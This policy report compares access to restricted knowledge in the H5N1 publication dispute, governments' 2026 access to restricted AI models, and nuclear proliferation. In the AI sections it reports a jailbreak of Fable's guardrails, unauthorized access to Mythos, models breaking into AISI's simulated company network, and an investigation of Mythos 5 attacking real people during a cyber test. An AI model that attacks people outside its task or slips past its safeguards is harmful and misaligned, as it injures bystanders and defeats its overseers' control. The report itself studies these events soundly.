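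In the interview *One world, one health*, the researcher Horby says Indonesia's refusal forced people to think about fair sharing. Peiris, the other researcher interviewed, calls the framework a start. He points out that WHO distributed vaccines and drugs to developing countries in the 2009 pandemic, though not enough for everyone. But that was two years before the framework took effect, so it is not evidence that the new contracts work.

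### The proposal to publish without the methods

The new framework was a few months old when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced his H5N1 results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had obtained similar results, and the US government had funded both groups. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, a British one, so each paper had to cross a border before publication.

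White House security staff saw the papers and raised concerns, and the US health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the recommendation on to the researchers and editors, who did not have to follow it.

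On December 20, 2011, the government also promised to work on secure access for people with a "legitimate need" for the missing details. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that both journals were waiting to learn how genuine researchers would get the details before deciding whether to cut the papers. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the government's statement and the other official texts of the dispute.

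Ten days later, WHO warned that the research must not undermine its new framework. The researchers had received their viruses through the WHO network before negotiations on the framework began, so the new rules did not strictly apply to them. But WHO insisted that sharing viruses and sharing benefits were equally important. A country that had sent viruses might well stop if it could not read what others had learned from them.

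### What a need-to-know channel required

Someone had to decide who needed the findings. Health officials tracking the virus in Asia and vaccine researchers clearly did, but there was no agreed test for either group. In *The fight over flu* (2012), a set of short comments by Fouchier, Osterhaus, Steinbruner and others, Kwok-Yung Yuen of the University of Hong Kong supported keeping the methods out of print, but wanted the directors of all public health laboratories in WHO's network to know which genetic changes to watch for. They would first have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

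It was also unclear who should choose the recipients. Fouchier and his colleague Ab Osterhaus objected to one country dominating the discussion, and asked whether the American board would also decide which foreign officials could read the full papers. John Steinbruner, who directed a security studies center at the University of Maryland, wanted WHO or another global health body to choose. He feared that national security agencies would vet people by citizenship and reject those from countries where terrorists had found refuge. Some of those countries had already had human deaths from H5N1 and were among the most likely places for a natural pandemic to begin.

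*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair said the United States did not intend to dominate a global issue. But the US government could not hand the decision to someone else. With one laboratory in the Netherlands and one journal operating internationally, no authority was "able and willing to decide on distribution," according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

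Recipients also had to keep the details to themselves. Steinbruner suggested letting approved experts read the papers only on a screen, and recording who had seen them and what they did with the information. This would discourage careless sharing, but it could not stop a reader from remembering a short list of genetic changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) adds that a recipient who built on the restricted details would eventually want to publish, and the new paper might reveal them. The channel would have needed penalties that applied in every recipient's country and rules for such follow-up work.

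Export law made selective sharing harder. American rules exempt fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Research loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. The researchers may then need a license to send the results abroad, or even to discuss them with a foreign colleague in the United States. A channel meant to get details to foreign health officials could therefore have made it illegal to send those details without a license. Other countries had their own export rules, which did not necessarily match the American ones.

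### The WHO meeting and the second vote

WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012. They included both lead researchers, the journals' editors, a member of the American board, officials from the agency that funded the work, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of the papers under strict security.

The group agreed that it could not set up a channel for sharing the findings selectively quickly enough. Governments would first have to agree on security, access, governance and liability, and health agencies needed the findings urgently. Some participants also doubted that leaving out the methods would achieve much, since the techniques were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and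 review its safety.

Two prominent Americans did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the board, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) also quotes Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, who thought the group's makeup favored openness. Many of its members were scientists, and WHO wanted to protect its fragile agreement on sharing viruses. This is a fair criticism of the group's judgment that the benefits outweighed the risks. But Keim and Fauci also accepted that a channel could not be ready soon, so that conclusion did not depend on the group's makeup.

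The lack of time was partly the government's fault. The meeting took place only eight weeks after the promise of secure access, but Steinbruner and his colleagues had studied a similar case about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system.

The American board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. The majority gave several reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The revised papers did not seem to make misuse possible in the near term, and new, unpublished evidence suggested that the findings would help track the virus. The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and would cooperate less.

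The minority thought that Fouchier's paper could still help someone misuse the research directly. It also doubted that the details would soon be much use to health officials, because existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous new strain before it spread. Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share such findings with selected people. Without one, the board had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one. The board did not rank its reasons, so this limitation cannot fully explain the vote.

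The health department accepted the recommendations on April 20, and both journals later published the papers. *Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or giving those details only to selected readers. *Science* supported an international system for doing so. A joint AI project could more easily control its own findings, because it would not have to persuade independent journals.

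### The Dutch export license

Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so American approval did not settle whether he could publish. The debate in the United States had surprised the Dutch government, which had few legal means of stopping a publication. According to slides published by UNODA (2015), the UN's disarmament office, an export license seemed to be the only instrument available. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reports that the health minister, Edith Schippers, said anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed such a license.

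Fouchier at first planned to publish without a license. A government spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the license in late April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the license requirement on principle. European rules, like the American ones, exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier claimed the exemption. But he had also described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines, which made it sound more like applied research. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In the summer of 2015 an appeals court annulled the ruling because the center already had its license and so had nothing to sue about. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence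 requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) points out that this left open whether the government had been entitled to demand a license.

The license was also poorly suited to sharing findings only with those who needed them. The government could allow or forbid the paper's export from the European Union, but once a journal published it, anyone could read it. In principle, a Dutch researcher might have avoided the requirement by publishing in a European journal, even though readers elsewhere could have had the article within minutes. For a joint AI project with staff in several countries, an agreement on access would achieve little if each government could still block a transfer under its own export law.

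### A fair list and a secret one

Affected countries had a good claim to the findings because they had supplied the viruses and their populations would probably suffer first if a similar strain appeared in nature. Their claim was more moral than legal. WHO's framework required laboratories that received viruses through its network to collaborate with scientists in the countries of origin and acknowledge them, but it did not clearly entitle those governments to every detail of later research. Still, Indonesia had shown what a country could do if it felt cheated, which gave the claim practical force.

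A fair list of recipients would have been long, which would have raised the risk of a leak. By early 2013 at least 15 countries had reported human cases, and the virus could spread to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the details within a year. With one reader in each of 15 countries, the risk of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 percent. With ten readers in each country, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. A government might need at least ten, because an official who knows what to look for would have to tell the laboratory staff in order to test samples from a whole country.

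This is a strong argument against relying on such a list for years, but a much weaker one for publishing at once, because even a leaky list may delay the disclosure that publication makes certain. Yuen thought that withholding the methods would at least allow time to stockpile drugs and vaccines. His plan would also have allowed many people to receive the genetic changes and far fewer to receive the methods. It might not have worked, because the board was also worried about the genetic changes, but giving every recipient the whole paper makes the problem worse than necessary.

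How long a finding must stay secret also matters. A software flaw has to stay secret only until users have repaired the software, but a way of making an influenza virus more dangerous stays useful to an attacker for much longer. Findings about a dangerous capability in an AI model may be closer to the influenza case, particularly if other developers could reproduce the capability and nobody has a defense against it. Governments that share AI test results must also decide who should see them.

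Euratom could send secret results to all its governments because they had agreed in advance on security gradings, vetting and penalties. WHO had many more members and no comparable rules, and was still trying to write some while two finished papers waited for publication. Ehrlich (2014), who had served on the American board, argued in *H5N1* that officials should have recognized the danger well before the results were ready to publish. She also thought secrecy had damaged the board's work, since its members could not correct leaks and false reports without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

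The United States did start looking earlier. A policy of March 2012 told agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to plan with the researchers how to communicate the results. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the H5N1 work, checked 785 projects and identified 10 as a serious concern, 7 of them on influenza. With so few projects, officials could reasonably discuss who should receive the findings before the research produced any. They would still miss results that nobody expected. Two years after the vote, Ehrlich wrote that it was still unresolved who should decide on restricted access.

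## Governments' access to restricted AI models in 2026

In 2026 AI companies chose to withhold some of their most capable models, unlike the scientists in the influenza dispute, who wanted to publish while governments hesitated. Governments had no treaty right to the models and had to ask for access. The companies offered use access on their own terms, which the US government could override.

### Mythos Preview and its first users

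On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release publicly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* puts the first group at about 50 organizations. Info.sk's Slovak-language report *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) puts it at about 40 and names only one outside the United States, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

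Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organizations. White House officials objected on security grounds, and some also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users without interfering with the government's own use. Members of a joint AI project would also compete for computing power, so a right of access would be of little use unless the agreement also specified how much capacity each member gets.

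The security concern was reasonable. Anthropic released Mythos only to a short list of users, but a small group of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access on the day the company announced the release, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026).

Some American agencies had access to Mythos, but *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that their technology leaders lacked clear direction on how to get and use the model. Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If so, the United States was using the model offensively while the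 only foreign government with access was testing it.

### The American order of June

Anthropic's next models came in two versions, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5 with extra guardrails meant to make it safe for the public. This kind of tiered access is cheap because the company trains one model and varies the safeguards, whereas a weaker export version of the F-35 would have needed separate development work. But if the guardrails fail, the public can use capabilities meant only for approved users.

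In June a company, identified as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), told the US government that it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users the abilities of Mythos. The Commerce Department then issued the June 12 order that led Anthropic to switch off both models.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official who complained instead that the company had not taken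 seriously enough a request to fix the problems.

The legal reasoning behind the order matters more for a joint project than who was right about the jailbreak. The department treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill that would let the department treat remote use as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the department's step unprecedented. The department partly justified the order by the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, but the order covered all foreigners worldwide, including allies' testers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada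 sued to overturn the order.

If the department's interpretation stands, a joint project with data centers in the United States might need an American license to serve its own members. Belfield's partnership would have all its computers there, and Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would have half.

The department lifted the order in stages. On June 26 it let about 100 American organizations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. On June 30 it removed the controls on both models, after Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to Engadget. Anthropic then had to work out with the government which international partners could have Mythos. During the same weeks the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. OpenAI did so but objected to this becoming the normal procedure.

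The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a claim in The Telegraph that Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House over a weekend for an exemption from the June order, and that a person close to President Trump saw "zero chance" of success. That is one unnamed person's account. There is better evidence that AISI's earlier access did not protect other British users. On June 16, while the ban was in force, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to both models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

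### The European Union's wait

The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. In late May, after a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission confirmed the offer on June 1, and the American order came eleven days later. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

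The American order was only one cause of the delay. Anthropic and the EU also argued for months about the type and scope of ENISA's access. In June they had still not settled what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. An agency that uses such a model to search its own networks for flaws could reveal those flaws to the company that runs the model. Members of a joint AI project would take the same risk with the project's operator and with the state that hosts its data centers.

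ENISA also received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber abilities the company restricted, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on September 1. The EU's negotiations took so long that this newer version was already in use when the Commission announced ENISA's access.

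| Model | Britain's AISI | The EU's ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Among the first users | No access |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Access before release | Testing it by September |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested it before public release | Testing it by September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access at release | No access |

### What Britain's institute could test

Britain's AISI, set up in November 2023, had the best access to restricted models of any institution outside the United States, but it had no legal right to that access. Its roughly 100 employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

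The British government is also reluctant to say which companies cooperate. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Members of a joint project would be unlikely to accept such an answer about a model they had paid for.

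In September, Anthropic excluded AISI from its pre-release testing for the first time. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI while letting similar American organizations test it, and did not publicly explain why. AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had told it no organization outside the United States had the model. Later that month, Politico cited two unnamed people, one of them a senior American official, in reporting that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

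It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons or because the US government wanted it to. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. On October 12 Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models," including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as an American reversal after British lobbying. Narayan did not name all the models, so it remained unclear whether AISI could now test Mythos 5.1.

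Narayan said the UK had gained access through talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Few other governments could have arranged such a gathering. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

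### What it published and whom it told

AISI gives its results to the companies first. The companies try to fix the problems and report back, as an AISI researcher explains in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI also publishes a good deal about models that most people cannot use, including a test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on December 1, 2026.

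For this test, AISI built the computer network of a fictional company, called Zero Energy, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. AISI protected the network well and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no password for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to obtain the credential that controls the Windows computers in the research department. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the defenses, and built or repaired their own tools.

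Both models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June, failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run.

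AISI described these results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because more money, better tools or a human partner could improve them. But the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team was watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI intended. The results are strong evidence of a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but much weaker evidence of how a well-defended company would fare against such an attack.

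AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off. A company can allow this without giving away the weights, and a government learns more from it than from testing the public version. The findings are also hazardous, because if any technique that the models invented works outside the simulation, an attacker could follow the complete record of a run as instructions. AISI described the techniques and their limits in a technical report, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised British organizations to review their risk assessments.

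Testing can also harm outsiders. In July, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulations of the situation to find out why. The model often assumed without good reason that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. A joint AI project that let every member test its models without safeguards would need to be confident that each member could contain them.

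AISI published that investigation in October even though it depended on Anthropic for access, which is evidence of its independence. But a tester that a company can exclude without giving a reason has to consider how the company will react to criticism. Writing a right to test into a joint project's founding agreement would reduce that pressure.

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have bodies similar to AISI, and Britain often helped to set them up. These bodies can read what AISI publishes, and some organizations abroad use its testing software. It is much less clear what AISI tells its foreign counterparts privately about dangerous results, or whether the international network of these institutes has common rules for handling secrets, comparable to Euratom's gradings and mutual recognition of clearances. Without such rules, AISI would have to decide case by case which foreign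 officials needed the details. That proved too difficult to arrange in time for the influenza papers. AISI's agreements with companies may also limit what it can share. AISI does work with the US government on testing, so the US, which already has the best access of its own, may also learn the most from AISI.

### How long withholding a model helps

Withholding a model keeps a capability scarce only until someone else releases a comparable model. Open-weight releases matter most here because anyone can download the weights. A government that does so has copy access without joining anything, and license terms do little to control how it then uses the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the license forbade it.

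The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In 2024, the research organization Epoch AI estimated a gap of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's estimate covered more than cyber tasks, so the two estimates do not form a single trend, but AISI's own figures suggest that the gap has narrowed.

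ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after the first approved users did. AISI estimates that such models have a lead of four to seven months over open-weight models, so the delay used up 43 to 75 percent of that lead. The same estimate would put open-weight models at the level of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI published its Zero Energy results at the start of December, so British organizations may have had only one to four months to prepare.

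These dates are rough. AISI's estimate is based on two recent models and one kind of task, and a model that matches an older one on average may still fail at a long attack on a whole network. The estimate counts from a closed model's release, although its developer may have used it internally for some time before that. It also assumes Chinese companies will keep publishing the weights of their best models, which they could stop doing at any time.

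Even a short lag can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out only a few months apart, but one failed every Zero Energy run while the other completed them. AISI also tests models without safeguards. These tests are a better guide to what an open model of similar ability could do than tests of the guarded version, because users can remove the safeguards from weights they have downloaded.

The extra months help only if defenders use them. Narayan said that advanced AI had helped two British government pilots find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that the government's monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight (ANI's *Build machines that serve us*). An organization that works that fast can fix many weaknesses during a four-month lead. But without access to the model, it has to wait for others to find the flaws in its systems,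 which is a good argument for giving allied governments early access. Chatham House also warns that excluding foreign institutes leaves less evidence and less trust for dealing with a shared crisis.

### Learning from a model's answers

Open weights come from developers who choose to release them. Distillation can spread a restricted model's abilities without its developer's consent. It works roughly like this:

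1. A developer collects many tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to the stronger model.
2. It saves the answers and discards those that fail a check, for example code that does not run.
3. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

The weaker model's developer never sees the stronger model's weights. With the weights, the developer could get more information from each answer, because a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is," the stronger model might assign 90 percent to Canberra and 8 percent to Sydney, and the weaker model could learn from both figures. A user with an ordinary account may see only the word "Canberra," but can make up for this by asking more questions.

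Ten thousand ordinary accounts that each send 100 requests a day and receive 1,000 tokens per answer collect a billion tokens daily. The Chinese companies that American agencies accused in September 2026 had allegedly collected billions of tokens in total. In a joint AI project, a ministry with 10,000 employees could also receive a billion tokens a day through its normal work, so the project could not identify distillation from volume alone.

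A restricted model is easier to monitor because it has fewer users, but the answers they receive may be more valuable. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Zero Energy test used 73.1 million tokens, so 14 such runs would use more than a billion, though much of that is probably text the model reread rather than new output. Even so, a government that saved the successful runs would have detailed examples of how to break into a network, produced with the safeguards off, and could train its own model on them. There is no suggestion that AISI has done this. A project could require testers to delete their records, but then nobody could check their results.

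Distillation requires a fairly capable model to start with, as well as chips and engineers. A member state could download an open-weight model and improve it with answers from the joint project's model. Good open models therefore make use access less safe.

### What would be different in a joint project

In 2026, governments dealt with competing companies. AISI could test GPT-6 Astra while it had no access to Mythos 5.1, and most users who lost Fable in June could turn to another company's model. If a joint project had the only leading model, a member that lost access would have no close substitute. MAGIC's ban on advanced research elsewhere would make this worse, since it would also stop the release of new open-weight models that could catch up.

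Members of a joint project would have a stronger legal claim to access than AISI or ENISA has now. In a paper for the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski advise Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order, whereas a treaty would bind the government that gave the order. To be of much use, the treaty would have to cover export controls explicitly, including whether a member's use of a model in an American data center counts as an export, and who decides if the host claims an emergency.

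A treaty right of access would not remove the practical difficulties. AISI and ENISA asked mainly to test models, which takes a few specialists and limited computing power. A member that wanted to use the project's model across its ministries would need far more capacity, reveal far more of its secrets to the operator, and collect far more answers that it could use to train its own model.

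## Did access lead to national programs?

Governments in the older projects had chances to use what they received in their own countries, and several later built national programs. Most of these governments had wanted a program before they got access, so access probably affected when they built one and how much it cost more than whether they built one.

The table also includes the Soviet Union and Pakistan, which had no right to anything from these projects but gained a great deal from them.

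| Project and country | Access | What it did not get | What it built afterward | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project: Britain | Posts for its scientists | Plutonium production, and all weapons data from 1946 | Bomb, 1952 | Returning staff, who set out to copy a known design |
| Manhattan Project: France | Jobs for a few scientists | Any formal right to results | Reactor, 1948; bomb, 1960 | Returning staff |
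| Manhattan Project: Canada | A committee seat and a joint laboratory | Weapons data from 1946 | Reactor, 1945; no bomb | No weapons program |
| Manhattan Project: Soviet Union | None | Everything | Bomb, 1949 | Theft |
| Intelsat: European members | Satellite service and technical data | American help with rival systems | Regional satellites in the 1980s | Own research, shared data and a legal way to run separate systems |
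| Euratom: France | Results of joint research | Most of the other members' own research | Bomb, 1960 | None known |
| Eurochemic: West Germany and Italy | Know-how through staff and contracts | Experience with a large plant | Small reprocessing plants | Own research and returning staff |
| Urenco: its three members | Know-how, plants and uranium | Very little | Plants inside the partnership | No known misuse |
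| Urenco: Pakistan | None | Everything | Enrichment plant; weapons tests, 1998 | Theft by a subcontractor's employee |
| Eurodif: Iran | A right to uranium | The technology, and in the end the uranium | Centrifuge program | Purchase of designs from Khan's network |
| F-35: Britain and Italy | Aircraft, and data for use on the F-35 | Source code | A new fighter, with Japan | No known copying |
| F-35: Turkey | Work on parts, and limited data | Source code, and in the end the aircraft | Kaan fighter, first flown in 2024 | No known copying |
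| Influenza research: countries with H5N1 | The findings, once journals published them | The methods until then | No comparable program | Open publication |

### Governments that already wanted a program

Britain's bomb project began before it had access to the American sites, so Britain would probably still have built a bomb without Los Alamos, but later and at greater cost. Turkey's fighter project began before its removal from the F-35 program, and Intelsat's European members had their own satellite research.

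Pakistan's government had also decided to build a bomb before A. Q. Khan copied Urenco's designs, and the designs did not lead to one quickly. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and that Pakistan is believed to have assembled its first weapon in 1990. That was more than fourteen years after Khan left the Netherlands. Without the theft, Pakistan would have depended much more on plutonium, so the theft may have mattered more to its program than Los Alamos did to Britain's.

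*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) dates the start of Iran's weapons program to its war with Iraq in the 1980s. By then, work on Iran's power reactor at Bushehr had stopped, and France was not delivering any uranium from Eurodif. Iran was getting so little that it is hard to argue access tempted it. The war would have been a strong motive even without the dispute over Eurodif.

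### Governments whose interest grew

The United States is the best example of a government that became more interested after receiving a partner's results. It began its all-out program after Britain reported in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, though American physicists might well have reached the same conclusion by themselves.

France is a more doubtful example. Its scientists in Montreal told de Gaulle about the bomb, but Joliot would surely have pressed for a program even if his former colleagues had never gone to Canada. Their experience there probably helped France build its first reactor sooner, but it is much harder to connect that experience with a bomb test fifteen years after they came home.

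Britain and Italy could probably have designed another fighter without the F-35, and the limits on their access made doing so more attractive. Canada and most of Eurochemic's members received a great deal of access but built little, which suggests that technical ability alone is not enough to tempt a government into a national program.

A dozen projects are too few to show how often access leads to a national program, particularly since most of these members were American allies. Political scientists have used data on every country to try to answer this question for nuclear technology.

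### The selection problem

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons and that half of them will succeed with or without help. Countries that want weapons have more reason to seek nuclear assistance, so 10 of the 20 get some, compared with 8 of the other 80.

Five of the 18 countries with assistance build a bomb (28 percent), compared with 5 of the 82 without it (6 percent). Assistance has no effect in this example, but it appears to make a bomb more than four times as likely. The error disappears if one compares only the countries that wanted weapons, because 5 out of 10 succeed in each group. In practice, researchers have to infer what a government wants from what it does.

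Suppliers also choose whom to help. Kroenig found in other research that states are more likely to give sensitive nuclear help to a country that shares an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy also has more reason to want a bomb. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that even in ordinary civil cooperation, suppliers follow strategic interests more than non-proliferation norms.

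### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapons

Kroenig studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as having received sensitive assistance if another state had helped it design or build nuclear weapons, given it a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Twelve countries qualified. By 2000 three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons, as did six of the roughly 144 others. North Korea, also one of the twelve, tested its first device in 2006.

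He then used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, he found that sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711 percent, to about eight times the risk without it. The estimate is imprecise, since his standard error implies a 95 percent range from about twice the risk to 28 times.

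Kroenig ran two further tests to address the selection problem. When he looked only at the 18 countries that had a weapons program at some point, assistance still more than quadrupled the risk, an increase of 338 percent. This is the more useful figure, since all these governments had shown that they wanted a bomb. He also matched each observation of a country with assistance to a similar one without it, and found an even larger effect, about thirteen times the risk. But he matched countries on measures such as income and alliances, and countries that are similar on these may differ greatly in how much they want a bomb.

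The main objection to the result is that it depends on very few countries. It remains statistically significant if one leaves out China, Israel or Pakistan, but not if one leaves out any two of them, as Kroenig acknowledges in a footnote. Some of the coding is also debatable. Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that failed to get a bomb because suppliers kept refusing to help, yet he lists it as a recipient of French help on reprocessing from 1980.

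The list also omits the multinational projects. Twelve of Eurochemic's thirteen members had no experience with reprocessing when they joined, and none of the twelve has built a bomb. Counting them as recipients would mean that 3 of 24 recipients had nuclear weapons by 2000, instead of 3 of 12. Without statistical controls, recipients would then be almost three times as likely as other countries to have the bomb, instead of six times. Many of these members had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so their restraint doesn't prove that the training was harmless. But members of a joint AI project would probably be more like these countries than like China in 1958.

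### Ordinary civil cooperation

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used a much broader measure, more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He found this even for seemingly innocent help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

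Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's data had given a different result for reactors. In *Importing the Bomb*, countries that received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the model. He thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty might explain this, because it offers countries civil technology in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons.

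Selection could affect Fuhrmann's result in two ways. A government that is thinking about a bomb may sign cooperation agreements to prepare for one, and a government that feels threatened may want both reliable electricity and a weapon. Fuhrmann also finds that threats strengthen the effect of cooperation. This could be because cooperation makes it easier for a threatened government to pursue a bomb, or because threatened governments seek more cooperation.

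International organizations also provide nuclear assistance. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's Technical Cooperation program, the most widely available source of such assistance. Miller cites the study as evidence that countries that receive technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle are more likely to seek weapons. The fuel cycle includes enrichment and reprocessing, so a country that already hoped to make bomb material would have good reason to ask for this aid. The result is still a warning for a joint AI project, because the aid came from the same agency that inspects nuclear sites.

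### Reactors and the decision to seek a bomb

Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek nuclear weapons. He listed 28 countries that had such reactors, finished or under construction, and never pursued a bomb. Eleven of these are weak examples, because seven inherited their reactors when they became independent and four never completed one.

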